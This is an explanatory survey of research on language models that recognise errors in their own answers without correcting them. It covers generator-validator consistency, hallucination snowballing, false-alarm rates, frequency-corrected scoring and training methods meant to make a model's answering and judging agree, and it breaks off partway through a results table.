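# Language models that find errors in their own answers but do not fix them

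## What does it mean for a model to find an error and not fix it?

A large language model can judge text as well as produce it, but its judgments do not always match its own answers. In September 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT answered 15 to the question "what is 7+8", but answered "False" to the prompt "7+8=15, True or False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) start from this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. A model acts as a generator when a prompt asks it for an answer, and as a validator when a prompt asks it whether a given answer is correct. They found that the two roles agreed about three times in four for GPT-4, then a leading model.

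In the ChatGPT example, the answer was right and the verdict was wrong. In the more puzzling case, the generator gives a wrong answer and the validator calls it wrong, but the model still fails to produce a better one. A model can recognise a mistake without having the knowledge needed to avoid it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare answering and detecting errors to recall and recognition in human memory. For example, someone who cannot name the capital of Australia may still be sure that it isn't Auckland.

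### How a model writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁) for token number *n*. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again. As *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) points out, each picked token becomes part of the input for all later tokens, and the model cannot revise it.

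Such a model can only add text to the end of its answer. If it has written "5 × 16 = 96", it can go on to write "wait, that should be 80", but it cannot remove the 96, and every later step will have it as part of its input. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) writes that "a mistake can only be followed by more text". *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes the resulting risk that an early error may spread through all the reasoning built on it.

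Some researchers have built models without this restriction. *SequenceMatch* (2023) added a backspace action to a token-by-token model. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trained models to produce a special reset token after starting an unsafe reply. The software then hides the abandoned text from the user, but the model still has it as input while writing the replacement. Diffusion language models revise a whole passage over many steps. Diab's own system, Reviser, writes by moving a cursor, inserting and deleting. After training on deliberate errors, it deleted a wrongly repeated token 85 to 87% of the time and a correct token only 1 to 4% of the time, but it rarely caught a wrong word that was plausible in context. These are experimental models, and Reviser's are tiny by current standards. The models in the main self-correction experiments can only append text.

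A model cannot delete text it has already written, so an error stays in its answer. The model could still add a correction afterward, so its failure to do so must have another cause.

### What a chat looks like to the model

A language model receives a chat as one continuous sequence of tokens, in which special markers open and close each message and a role label identifies whose message it is. OpenAI documents the format for its open-weight gpt-oss models with the example question "What is 2 + 2?" The text begins with an opening marker, the word "user", the question and a closing marker. Another opening marker and the word "assistant" follow, and the model continues the text from there. It first writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning that precedes the answer (here, in part, "Simple arithmetic. Provide answer."), and then the answer. The format has five roles: system, developer,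 user, assistant and tool.

According to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, the application sets the role and the model generates only the content (OpenAI, 2024). An experimenter can therefore put a sentence that the model never wrote under the assistant label. Tsui (2025) did this in *Self-Correction Bench* with the sum 1 + 1. When "The answer is 3" was in the model's own turn, the model ended its turn without correcting the error. When the same words were in the user's message, the model replied that the answer was 2. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot.

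### Detecting, locating and correcting

Suppose a model is asked how many candles a shop has left if it receives 5 boxes of 16 and throws away 12 broken ones. The correct solution is 5 × 16 = 80, then 80 − 12 = 68. Suppose the model instead writes 5 × 16 = 96, then 96 − 12 = 84. The only mistake is in the multiplication, since the subtraction is correct for the number it starts from. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives this false product as an example of a planted error.

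Yin Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separates three abilities that are often grouped together as "self-correction". Error detection means saying that the solution contains an error. Error location means naming the step where the first error occurs, here the multiplication. Error correction means producing the right answer, 68. Yin Li counts a correction as successful whenever the final answer is right, regardless of how the model reached it. A model can therefore succeed by re-solving the problem from scratch, without noticing the original error.

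If the model first judges its answer of 84 and then answers again, four things can happen.

- **Flagged and fixed.** The model calls 84 wrong and then answers 68.
- **Flagged and not fixed.** It calls 84 wrong, then either repeats 84 or offers some other wrong number, such as 74.
- **Not flagged but fixed.** It calls 84 correct, or passes over it in silence, and then works out 68 anyway.
- **Neither.** It calls 84 correct and its second answer is wrong too, usually because it is 84 again.

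Silent fixes are common enough to complicate measurement. Chen and colleagues found that models told to audit reasoning with a planted error often derived the right answer again without mentioning the bad step. They count this as a failure because the model must name the wrong claim and reject it, whereas Yin Li's scale counts it as a success. Two studies of the same behaviour could therefore report opposite results, depending on which scale their "correction rate" uses.

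Kumaran and colleagues report enough figures to estimate all four outcomes for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered 75.5% of 7,227 quiz questions correctly. They then showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct (Y or N), and asked the question again with that verdict in the prompt. Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had accepted. In both groups, roughly a third of the new answers were right. Multiplying these rates gives the following estimates for every 100 wrong first answers.

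| | Second answer right | Second answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as wrong | about 10 | about 22 |
| Accepted as correct | about 6 | about 62 |

The 22 in the upper right corner are the errors Gemma found but did not fix. It changed nearly all of those answers, but replaced one wrong answer with another. On quiz questions, most failures after a correct flag seem to happen because the model lacks the right fact, not because it ignores the flag. Arithmetic could differ, because a model can recompute a product but not the name of a film director. The largest cell by far is the one where the model neither noticed an error nor improved anything.

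### Where the check takes place

A model can check its answer within the same response, in a later turn of the conversation, or in a new conversation. Its context contains different text in each case, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

When a model checks an answer while still writing it, the check has to appear in the text of that answer. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four open models, with 7 to 15 billion parameters each, state a percentage confidence after every step of a maths solution. A stronger model then located the first wrong step in each of 2,017 faulty solutions. At that step, the average stated confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence dropped by ten points or more on 8.7% of errors in Llama-3.1-8B, and on fewer than 2% in the other three. Models can sometimes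 correct themselves midway, however. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models recovered, unprompted, from errors that the experimenters had introduced into their reasoning, although they commonly missed simple ones. According to the paper, these planted errors may have been easier to spot than a model's own.

In a later turn, the user or a program asks whether the finished answer is right. The validator does not always see everything the generator wrote. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tells developers to drop the earlier chain of thought once the model has given its final answer, except where tool calls are involved. In the candle problem, the validator might then see the 84 but not the line containing the 96, so it could hardly locate an error in the missing step. Kumaran and colleagues compressed this setting into a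 single new prompt containing the question, the words "Your answer:" followed by the model's answer, and the request for a verdict.

A fresh conversation contains only what someone pastes in from the old one. The validator queries of Li and colleagues work this way. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in fresh sessions with reviews in the original session, using 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of real errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are real. Fresh-session reviews scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, close enough to the fresh-session score that the difference could be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of Song's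 paper claimed that fresh sessions had a clear advantage over the single review too. Song withdrew that claim after finding that it came from one of three runs, and after excluding another run whose records could not be verified. The experiment also gives little evidence about natural mistakes, because the planted errors were not the model's own.

### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

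Yin Li reports that GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions to school maths problems (82%), while Claude 3 Haiku flagged 15 of 148 (10%). Both models are old, but the comparison would be hard to interpret for any model, because the detection test used only wrong solutions and so did not measure how often a model flags correct ones.

A validator that labels every answer "incorrect" would detect all 168 of GPT-3.5's errors, but it would also reject all 332 of its correct solutions. One that labels answers "incorrect" at random 82% of the time would match GPT-3.5's detection rate. Neither validator's verdicts carry any information about which answers are wrong. To tell whether a validator can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, we also need its false-alarm rate, the share of right answers it labels wrong. Yin Li does not report this rate, so GPT-3.5's 82% could reflect an ability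 to recognise errors or a tendency to label most answers wrong.

The detection rate can be misleading on its own. Gemma flagged only 32% of its wrong answers, but it also flagged only about 2% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, that is roughly eight justified flags and one or two false ones, so about five of every six flags were justified. If it had flagged every answer, about one flag in four would have been justified. Kumaran and colleagues summarise the two rates with a statistic called d′ (d-prime), which converts each rate to a position on a normal curve and takes the distance between them. It is zero when a model flags right and wrong answers at the same rate, and it was 1.67 for Gemma.

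The opposite habit, always saying "correct", distorts a different score. Li and colleagues observe that a validator with this habit would agree with its generator every time. To prevent this, they had the generator also write deliberately wrong answers on some tasks, and on others they had the validator choose between two options in random order.

False alarms also do harm when a model revises its answer because of them. When Theron replaced the models' stated confidence with 10% at the step where an error had occurred, they reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the figure was 95%. Placing the same 10% after a correct step lowered their success by as much as 22.8 points. ChatGPT's "False" in reply to 7+8=15 was a false alarm, and any revision based on it could only have made the answer worse.

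### The question for the evidence

When a model answers 84, later calls that answer wrong, and could have reached the correct answer, 68, all along, something kept its judgment from affecting what it wrote. The model may have had no internal signal that it was making an error as it wrote. It may have had that signal but not used it. Or it may form the judgment only when someone asks, because reading a finished answer is a different computation from producing one.

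Theron's flat confidence figures are what a missing verdict would produce, but a stated percentage is only more text, and the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each token) might contain signs of an error that the percentage doesn't reflect. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of four small models as they judged sums such as 5+8=16. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the check on the sum ran in the middle layers, largely by comparing digits, before the higher layers had finished working out the sum. This is evidence that computing a sum and checking it are separate calculations, at least in models of that size. The result of Kumaran and colleagues falls between the accounts. A simple classifier could predict whether Gemma would accept or reject its answer from the activations at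 the line break just after that answer. The request for a verdict came later in the prompt, so this information was present before the model was asked for it, but only after the answer was complete.

The difference also matters in practice. If the signal exists while the model is writing, a prompt or a little extra training might get the model to use it in the answer. If the signal forms only after the last token, the model needs a second attempt to use it.

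## How often does a model reject the answer it has just given?

The simplest way to measure this is to ask a model a question, ask the same model whether its answer is right, and count how often it says yes. Li and colleagues start from this measure. For example, the model, acting as generator, rewrites a sentence to make it funnier. The same model, acting as validator, is then asked whether the result is funnier than the original. Under the naive definition, the two responses are consistent whenever the validator answers yes.

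Since a validator that always says yes would get a perfect score, Li and colleagues made the consistent verdict vary at random.

On three tasks, the generator's prompt asks at random for either a correct or an incorrect answer. The generator and validator are consistent if the validator accepts an answer that was meant to be correct or rejects one that was meant to be incorrect. In one example, a model was asked "What is 89541 − 9374?" and wrote 80167 as its correct answer and 98815 as its incorrect one, so a consistent validator has to accept 80167 and reject 98815. On the other three tasks, the validator chooses between options A and B, only one of which fits what the generator set out to write, and the options are assigned to the letters at random. In both setups, a validator that always gives the same reply agrees with the generator half the time, so the chance score is 50%.

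### Scores on six tasks

Li and colleagues ran the test in June 2023 on three OpenAI models and on Alpaca-30B, an open model. The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs.

| Task | What the generator writes | What the validator decides | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A right and a wrong result for a sum of up to five digits | Is this result right? | 67.7 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
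| Plan arithmetic | 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 with one number changed, so that the total becomes 52 (or doesn't) | Does the new sum equal 52? | 66.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Prompt prioritisation | A text in the voice of a persona, on a topic that conflicts with the persona's views | Which of two personas wrote this? | 79.6 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | A correct and a misleading answer | Which one is correct? | 89.6 | 95.3 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
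| Style transfer | A sentence rewritten in a given style | Which version has more of the style? | 92.6 | 94.3 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Harmful questions | A harmless (or harmful) reply to a harmful question | Is the reply harmful? | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | | | 79.1 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. GPT-4 was consistent on 95% of trivia questions but only 52% of the persona texts, barely above chance. Alpaca's consistency was within four points of chance on four of the six tasks. The averages for OpenAI's models cover only five tasks because Li and colleagues excluded those models' scores on the harmful questions, which all received the same stock reply.

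### What a disagreement can mean

GPT-4's average consistency of 75.8% doesn't mean that it rejected 24% of its own answers. In some inconsistent pairs the generator was right and the validator wrong, as when ChatGPT denied that 7+8=15, while in others the validator caught a mistake.

A pair can also count as inconsistent because the generator gave a good answer when the prompt asked for a bad one. Four of the six tasks (arithmetic, plan arithmetic, trivia and harmful questions) ask for both good and bad answers. For example, a model trained to be harmless might write a harmless reply when asked for a harmful one. If the validator then correctly calls the reply harmless, the pair still counts as inconsistent.

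The persona task has a similar problem. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the generator had to play a gun control advocate writing about the benefits of the Second Amendment. It wrote that the right to bear arms is critical, following the task but dropping the persona. When the validator was asked which persona was more likely to have written this, it reasonably chose an advocate of the Second Amendment. Some of GPT-4's low score on this task may reflect the same failure to follow instructions, but we can't tell how much from the consistency score alone.

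A model also counts as consistent when it gives a wrong answer and then judges it correct. A consistency score therefore measures how often a model's verdicts agree with its answers. To find out how often a model rejects its own mistakes, a researcher has to start from answers known to be wrong.

### False claims that a model can recognise separately

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) measured how often models reject their own answers. They used 1,500 yes/no questions, 500 of each of three types, designed so that a wrong answer would come with a false claim that is easy to check.

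- **Prime numbers.** "Is 9677 a prime number?" Every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so a model that answered no had to invent a factorisation.
- **Senators.** Each question names a state and a college, such as New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania, and asks whether any senator from that state went to that college. The right answer was always no, so a model that answered yes had to attribute the wrong state or college to someone.
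- **Flights.** The prompt lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. The right answer was again always no, so a yes had to rest on a flight that doesn't exist.

ChatGPT began 98% of its replies with yes or no, and GPT-4 began 96% that way, with the explanation coming afterwards. ChatGPT gave the wrong answer to 60% of the questions and GPT-4 to 83%. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685.

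Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claim and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. It had also named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, but in the new conversation it said he went to Bowdoin College.

| False claims that the model rejected | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
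| Flights | 396 of 410 (97%) | 417 of 442 (94%) |
| Prime numbers | 125 of 339 (37%) | 346 of 374 (93%) |
| Senators | 98 of 153 (64%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |

Zhang and colleagues report that, on average, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The ChatGPT average should be 66%, because their table converts 98 of 153 to 68.6% instead of 64.1%. In the version published in 2024, they added Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, which rejected 94% of its false claims. They also repeated the tests on the OpenAI models in March 2024 and report that the new results support the same conclusions.

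One explanation for hallucination snowballing is the order in which the model writes. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and theoretical results suggest that no model of this kind can work out in one step whether a large enough number is prime, or whether two cities are connected in a large enough set of flights. If the first token has to be yes or no, it will often be wrong. The model then continues in a way that fits that answer, so its explanation of a wrong answer has to contain something false.

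If this is right, letting the model reason before it answers should help, and it did. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", GPT-4's errors fell from 88% to 4% on flights, from 75% to 7% on primes and from 87% to zero on senators. GPT-4 still recognised the false claim in 55 of the 58 remaining errors. In the 2024 version, the same prompt gave mixed results for Llama-2. It also helped much less on harder questions that combined three problems, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still got more than half wrong.

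These recognition rates are far higher than the 32% of wrong quiz answers that Gemma flagged in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, probably in part because the errors arise differently. A model that names the wrong film director usually lacks the information it would need to check the name. But a model that invents a factorisation to justify its answer of "no" may be able to divide 9677 by 13 correctly when the prompt asks only for that.

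Another reason may be the test itself. The correct verdict on every false claim was no, and the study doesn't report how often the models wrongly reject true claims, such as that a real factor divides a number. A model biased towards answering no to questions about divisibility would score well here. ChatGPT showed no such bias on the primes, where it accepted 63% of its invented factors, but GPT-4's 93% could partly reflect one. The models also judged only the supporting claim, not the original answer. Rejecting the claim that 3 divides 10733 removes the model's reason for calling the number composite, but doesn't establish that it is prime.

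The models in these experiments are old. There is evidence about how false claims cluster in newer models' answers, but not about whether the models recognise them as false. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied long factual answers by open models, including the Qwen3 family. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, but their errors clustered more. In the smallest (0.6 billion parameters), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. This ratio rose with size, reaching 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model, while the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%.

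Runs of errors could also arise because some parts of a topic are harder than others. Chakrabarti compared claims only within answers that mixed true and false ones, which removes differences in difficulty between topics but not within a single answer. He also never asked the model about the claims in a separate conversation, so some of the false ones may reflect ordinary gaps in its knowledge.

### Why a low probability is not disbelief

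Yes-or-no verdicts on sampled answers cover only what the model happened to write. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test that covers all the candidate answers. It gives each candidate a generator score, the log-odds that the model would write it, and a validator score, the log-odds of "Yes" when a prompt asks whether the candidate is correct. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) The model counts as consistent if the two scores correlate strongly.

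The sentence completions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, often don't match its answers to yes-or-no questions. The model strongly preferred "Yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but "mammal" was a fairly unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". "Fruit" was the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

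The olive case looks like a real contradiction, but the poodle case may not be one. Someone who completes "A poodle is a kind of" with "dog" hasn't denied that poodles are mammals. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the question "What's an example of a noble gas?" The question has seven right answers, but nobody would expect a speaker to say "oganesson" as often as "helium". The probability of an answer depends on whether it is right and how common it is.

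They separate the two with a model of an idealised agent. The agent is unsure which answers are right, so it has a probability for every possible list of right answers. When someone asks it a question, it draws one list according to those probabilities and names an item from it. When someone asks for a wrong answer, it draws a list and names something that is not on it. Three probabilities describe how this agent treats a given answer:

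- p_V, the probability that the answer is right, which is what a consistent validator reports
- p_G, the probability of giving the answer when asked for a right one
- p_G′, the probability of giving it when asked for a wrong one

To give an answer as a right one, the agent must first draw a list that includes it and then pick it. So p_G is p_V times the average chance of picking the answer when it is on the list. In the same way, p_G′ is (1 − p_V) times the average chance of picking it, as a wrong answer, when it is off the list. Dividing one equation by the other gives the theorem:

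p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) × r

Here r is the chance of picking the answer when it is off the list, divided by the chance when it is on the list. If the two chances are equal, r is 1.

Suppose the agent gives xenon a 0.9 probability of being a noble gas but names it only 2% of the time when it is eligible. It gives oxygen a probability of only 0.1 but names it 30% of the time when it is eligible, because oxygen is a familiar word. The numbers below are for r = 1.

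| | Xenon | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is right (p_V) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of naming it when eligible | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Asked for a right answer (p_G) | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 |
| Asked for a wrong answer (p_G′) | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 | 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 |
| p_G / p_G′ | 9 | 0.11 |

The ratio recovers the agent's beliefs exactly, since odds of 9 correspond to a probability of 0.9 and odds of 0.11 to a probability of 0.1. But p_G alone is misleading, because this agent says "oxygen" more often than "xenon" even though it has no contradictory beliefs.

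A consistent agent will therefore sometimes reject its own answer. About 3% of the time the agent says "oxygen", and if then asked whether oxygen is a noble gas, it gives a probability of 0.1, which amounts to a no. A generator-validator test would record an inconsistency, although the agent was only uncertain and drew an unlucky list.

This result rests on two assumptions that limit how far it applies to language models. The first is that the agent picks its list at random, as a language model does when the software samples tokens according to their probabilities. An agent that always acted on its most probable list would never have said "oxygen". The second is that r is close to 1. It may be far from 1, because xenon is one of only seven possible right answers but one of thousands of possible wrong ones. If the agent named xenon 2% of the time as a right answer but 1% of the time as a wrong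 one, r would be 0.5, and p_G / p_G′ would be 18, twice the true odds. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that r is intractable to estimate even in simple cases.

Still, the correction helps on real models without any training. Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often the generator score ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. For Gemma-2-9B on prompts with checkable instructions, such as a minimum number of words, the raw score did so 57.5% of the time. Subtracting the log-probability of the same text without any prompt, an easy-to-compute approximation of p_G′, raised this to 81.0% and raised the correlation with the validator from 0.16 to 0.44. For the newer Gemma-4-31B on Python exercises, the same correction improved the ranking from 65.7% to 72.9% but lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22. Prompting the model for a wrong answer instead, which is closer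 to the theorem, gave a correlation of 0.39. So part of the apparent gap between the two roles comes from comparing the wrong quantities, but much of it remains after correction.

### Making the two roles agree

If a model's two roles disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so it seems reasonable that making them agree would make the model more accurate. Li and colleagues tried this with consistency fine-tuning, which needs no correct answers from outside. They collected pairs of generator and validator responses from Alpaca-30B, threw away the inconsistent pairs, trained the model on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model. Consistency rose from 59.9% to 93.0% after two rounds and 94.1% after three. Letting Alpaca reason step by step on the two arithmetic tasks, without any training, raised its average only to 65.1%. Training on the unfiltered pairs gave only 63.4%, so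 the improvement came mainly from the filtering.

The filter works because answers that both roles support are more often right. On trivia, the consistent answers scored 10% higher than the inconsistent ones. Li and colleagues report average accuracy gains of 16% for the generator and 6.3% for the validator in their abstract, but 14% and 6.5% in the body of the paper. The generator's score on persona texts doubled from 42% to 84% after three rounds, while its trivia accuracy rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%. According to Li and colleagues, when one role is much stronger than the other, the pairs that pass the filter mostly reflect the stronger role, and training improves only the weaker one.

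But the filter does not check whether an answer is true. The generator and validator share the same parameters, so a false belief learned in training can affect both. If the validator approves a wrong answer, that answer stays in the training data and the model learns to repeat it. This may have happened with plan arithmetic. After three rounds, Alpaca was 97.0% consistent on this task, but its generator was right only 47.5% of the time, up from 44.1% at the start. If half the prompts asked for a right answer, about a quarter of all pairs would contain an unintended mistake, and the validator would have had to accept nearly all of them to reach 97%. That is hard to reconcile with the validator's 96.3% accuracy on the task, so the figures may come from different test items.

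In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) left the model unchanged and looked for agreement between its two roles, generator and validator, when it answers. The roles play a game over a fixed set of candidate answers. A coin toss decides whether the generator should pick a correct or an incorrect answer. The validator sees only the chosen candidate and guesses the result of the toss. Both score a point if the guess is right, so they do well by agreeing on which candidates count as correct.

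This game also has bad solutions. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the players can score every time by agreeing that "Nairobi" means correct and "Honolulu" means incorrect. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise each player for moving away from the language model's original probabilities. The software updates both players' strategies 5,000 times and then ranks the candidates by the result. The penalty makes agreement on Nairobi unlikely if the model initially favours Honolulu, but it also keeps both players close to the misconception if the model starts out with it.

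The gains varied by task. On a hard set of school science questions, Meta's LLaMA-7B rose from 47.3% correct with ordinary ranking to 58.7%, and on high-school reading comprehension LLaMA-13B rose from 47.9% to 62.8%. On school maths, LLaMA-13B scored 23.0%, compared with 22.5% for a majority vote over the same 20 sampled solutions. On a broad knowledge test, LLaMA-7B scored 39.9%, no better than the 40.4% it reached when the validator alone chose the answer.

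Jacob and colleagues got much of the improvement without the game, using a simpler method that they included for comparison. It ranks each candidate by its probability when the prompt asks for an answer, relative to its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect answer. This puts the candidates in the same order as p_G / p_G′. The method brought LLaMA-7B to 56.5% on the science questions, compared with 58.7% for the game. The correction for common answers was therefore already known to be useful three years before the theorem that explains it.

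RankAlign, which Rodriguez and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains the validator to rank pairs of candidate answers in the same order as the generator. It raised the correlation between the generator's and validator's scores by an average of 31.8 points, where 100 is perfect correlation, but accuracy did not improve with it. On a task of naming the category a thing belongs to, Gemma-2-2B's correlation rose from 76.4 to 94.2, while its validator got slightly worse at telling right from wrong (from 97.0% to 93.5% on the ranking measure). On a task of finding synonyms in context, the correlation rose from 58.4 to 76.6, but the generator's accuracy fell from 77.7% to 51.1%.

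In the noble-gas example, the agent outputs "oxygen" more often than "xenon", so a validator trained to follow the raw generator scores would wrongly learn to score oxygen higher. Rodriguez and colleagues also trained the generator to follow the validator. On the category task, where the validator was very accurate, this raised the generator's accuracy from 83.7% to 90.2%.

Their 2026 method, FLORA, also follows the validator, but applies the frequency correction first. Given two responses to the same prompt, it trains the model to give the higher corrected generator score to the one the validator prefers. It also uses some examples with known correct answers and leaves out pairs in which the validator's preference contradicts a known answer. This removes some of the cases in which both roles would otherwise agree on an error. On the Python exercises, Gemma-4-31B ranked right programs above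 wrong ones 72.9% of the time before FLORA and 94.2% after, and the correlation between the roles rose from 0.22 to 0.76. The validator also became more accurate.

The known answers may account for a good part of this. Training on the labelled examples alone took Gemma-4-31B to 84.5%. On the same exercises, it took Qwen-3.5-9B to 94.1%, better than the 88.9% reached with FLORA.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested FLORA on fixed sets of candidate responses, many of them written by other models. The sets included correct but unlikely programs, which the researchers made by putting the variable names in capital letters. They didn't show that the model's own most likely answer was right more often. A corrected score can rank xenon above oxygen while "oxygen" remains the more likely reply, as with the noble-gas agent.

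## Are language models better at judging answers than at producing them?

A consistency score measures how often a model's two roles, generator and validator, agree, but not which role is better. If the validator is usually better, a model can improve its answers by checking them. Otherwise, checking takes computing time and may replace right answers with wrong ones. The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a model judges answers better than it produces them, so it is negative when the model is better at producing them.

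### Reasons to expect a gap, and a reason for doubt

As the comparison with human memory suggests, a fact is often easier to recognise than to recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out a further reason why recognition is easier for language models. A verdict is usually a choice between two tokens, such as "True" and "False", while an answer requires a series of choices from the whole vocabulary, with a chance of error at each one.

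Checking a solution can also take less work than finding one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a puzzle with nine variables, *a* to *i*. The solver has to set each variable to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, such as "*g* is false, or *f* is true, or *a* is true". There are 2⁹ = 512 possible settings, and each additional variable doubles the number. But checking a proposed setting takes only one pass through the list. For example, a setting with *g* true, *f* false and *a* false breaks the condition above. Most computer scientists believe that finding solutions to large puzzles of this kind is unavoidably harder than checking them, although nobody has proved it.

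Some tasks have no quick check. To find out whether 505579 + 900050 is 1505629, a model will probably do the addition again. A second attempt may catch a careless slip, but if the mistake came from something the model learned wrongly, the check will go wrong in the same way. Saunders and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a model that understood the flaws in its answer could perhaps have avoided them. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lu and colleagues that similarity between generator and verifier limits how much a model can gain from checking itself.

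A model can also check an answer using a different method from the one that produced it. For example, GPT-4 made up a factor of 9677, then rejected it in a new conversation. So we should expect models to judge answers better on some tasks than on others.

### Recognising a flawed answer and naming the flaw

Saunders and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained five language models of different capability to summarise one aspect of a text. One question asks for the setting of a story about a quiet king. The summary describes a medieval kingdom, but the king is Steve from the video game Minecraft. The models had three tasks:

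- **Generate.** Write the summary.
- **Discriminate.** Give a probability that the summary contains a flaw.
- **Critique.** Describe a flaw in words. Here the critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

Each model learned all three tasks together from human examples, so the generator and the critic had the same knowledge available.

Summaries, probabilities and written critiques can't be compared directly, so Saunders and colleagues scored generating, judging and critiquing by the quality of the summaries that each produces or selects. The generator's score, G, is the average quality of a single summary. For the discriminator's score, D, the model writes two summaries of the same text and the experimenters keep the one it rates less likely to be flawed. For the critic's score, C, the model writes a critique of each summary, a person decides whether each critique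 is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the experimenters keep the summary with the less serious flaw. The gaps are the differences between these scores. For example, if 30% of single summaries were flawless, compared with 40% of those chosen by the discriminator and 36% of those chosen using the critiques, D would be 10 percentage points higher than G and 4 points higher than C.

Because both summaries answer the same question, a discriminator gets no credit for recognising that a question is hard.

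The models were better at judging and critiquing answers than at producing them, except on tasks a model couldn't do at all. They could also tell that a summary was poor more often than they could say what was wrong with it. This gap did not shrink in larger models, although their critiques improved. It also appeared on the true-or-false puzzles, but reversed on six-digit addition and on a set of reading-comprehension questions.

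A model might recognise a poor summary without being able to name a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may pick up on the writing style of a particular human contributor whose summaries are often flawed. The reversal on addition may be partly due to how they measured C. A critic can propose a flaw with low confidence, and the measurement discards the critique if it is invalid, but it does not filter the discriminator's judgements in this way.

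The scores for summaries also depend on human judges who miss flaws. When people looked for flaws in the best model's summaries without help, they found at least one in 54% of them. When they could also see critiques written by the model, they found flaws in 78%. Some of the extra flaws were trivial. But in a separate test with misleading summaries, the critiques raised the share of planted flaws that people found from 27% to 45%. The size of the gaps is therefore less certain for summaries than for the arithmetic and logic tasks, where a program could check every answer.

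### Choosing among a model's own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models that had received no special training in judging could also choose well among answers. They had each model answer every question several times, with enough randomness to make the answers vary. The model's score as a generator is the score of an answer picked at random from this set, and its score as a validator is the score of the answer it picks when it sees the whole set. Since both scores come from the same candidates, they have the same highest and lowest possible values. The gain from judging is the validator's score minus the generator's.

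The experiments used 1,319 school maths problems, 17,944 trivia questions, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and 160 open-ended instructions. GPT-4 graded the responses to the open-ended instructions out of ten. The table gives the percentage of good answers for six of the 14 models, first for random picks and then for the model's own picks.

| Model | School maths | Trivia | Misconceptions |
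|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.0 → 46.2 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 28.9 → 29.4 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| LLaMA-3 8B Instruct | 76.9 → 77.9 | 48.7 → 49.3 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
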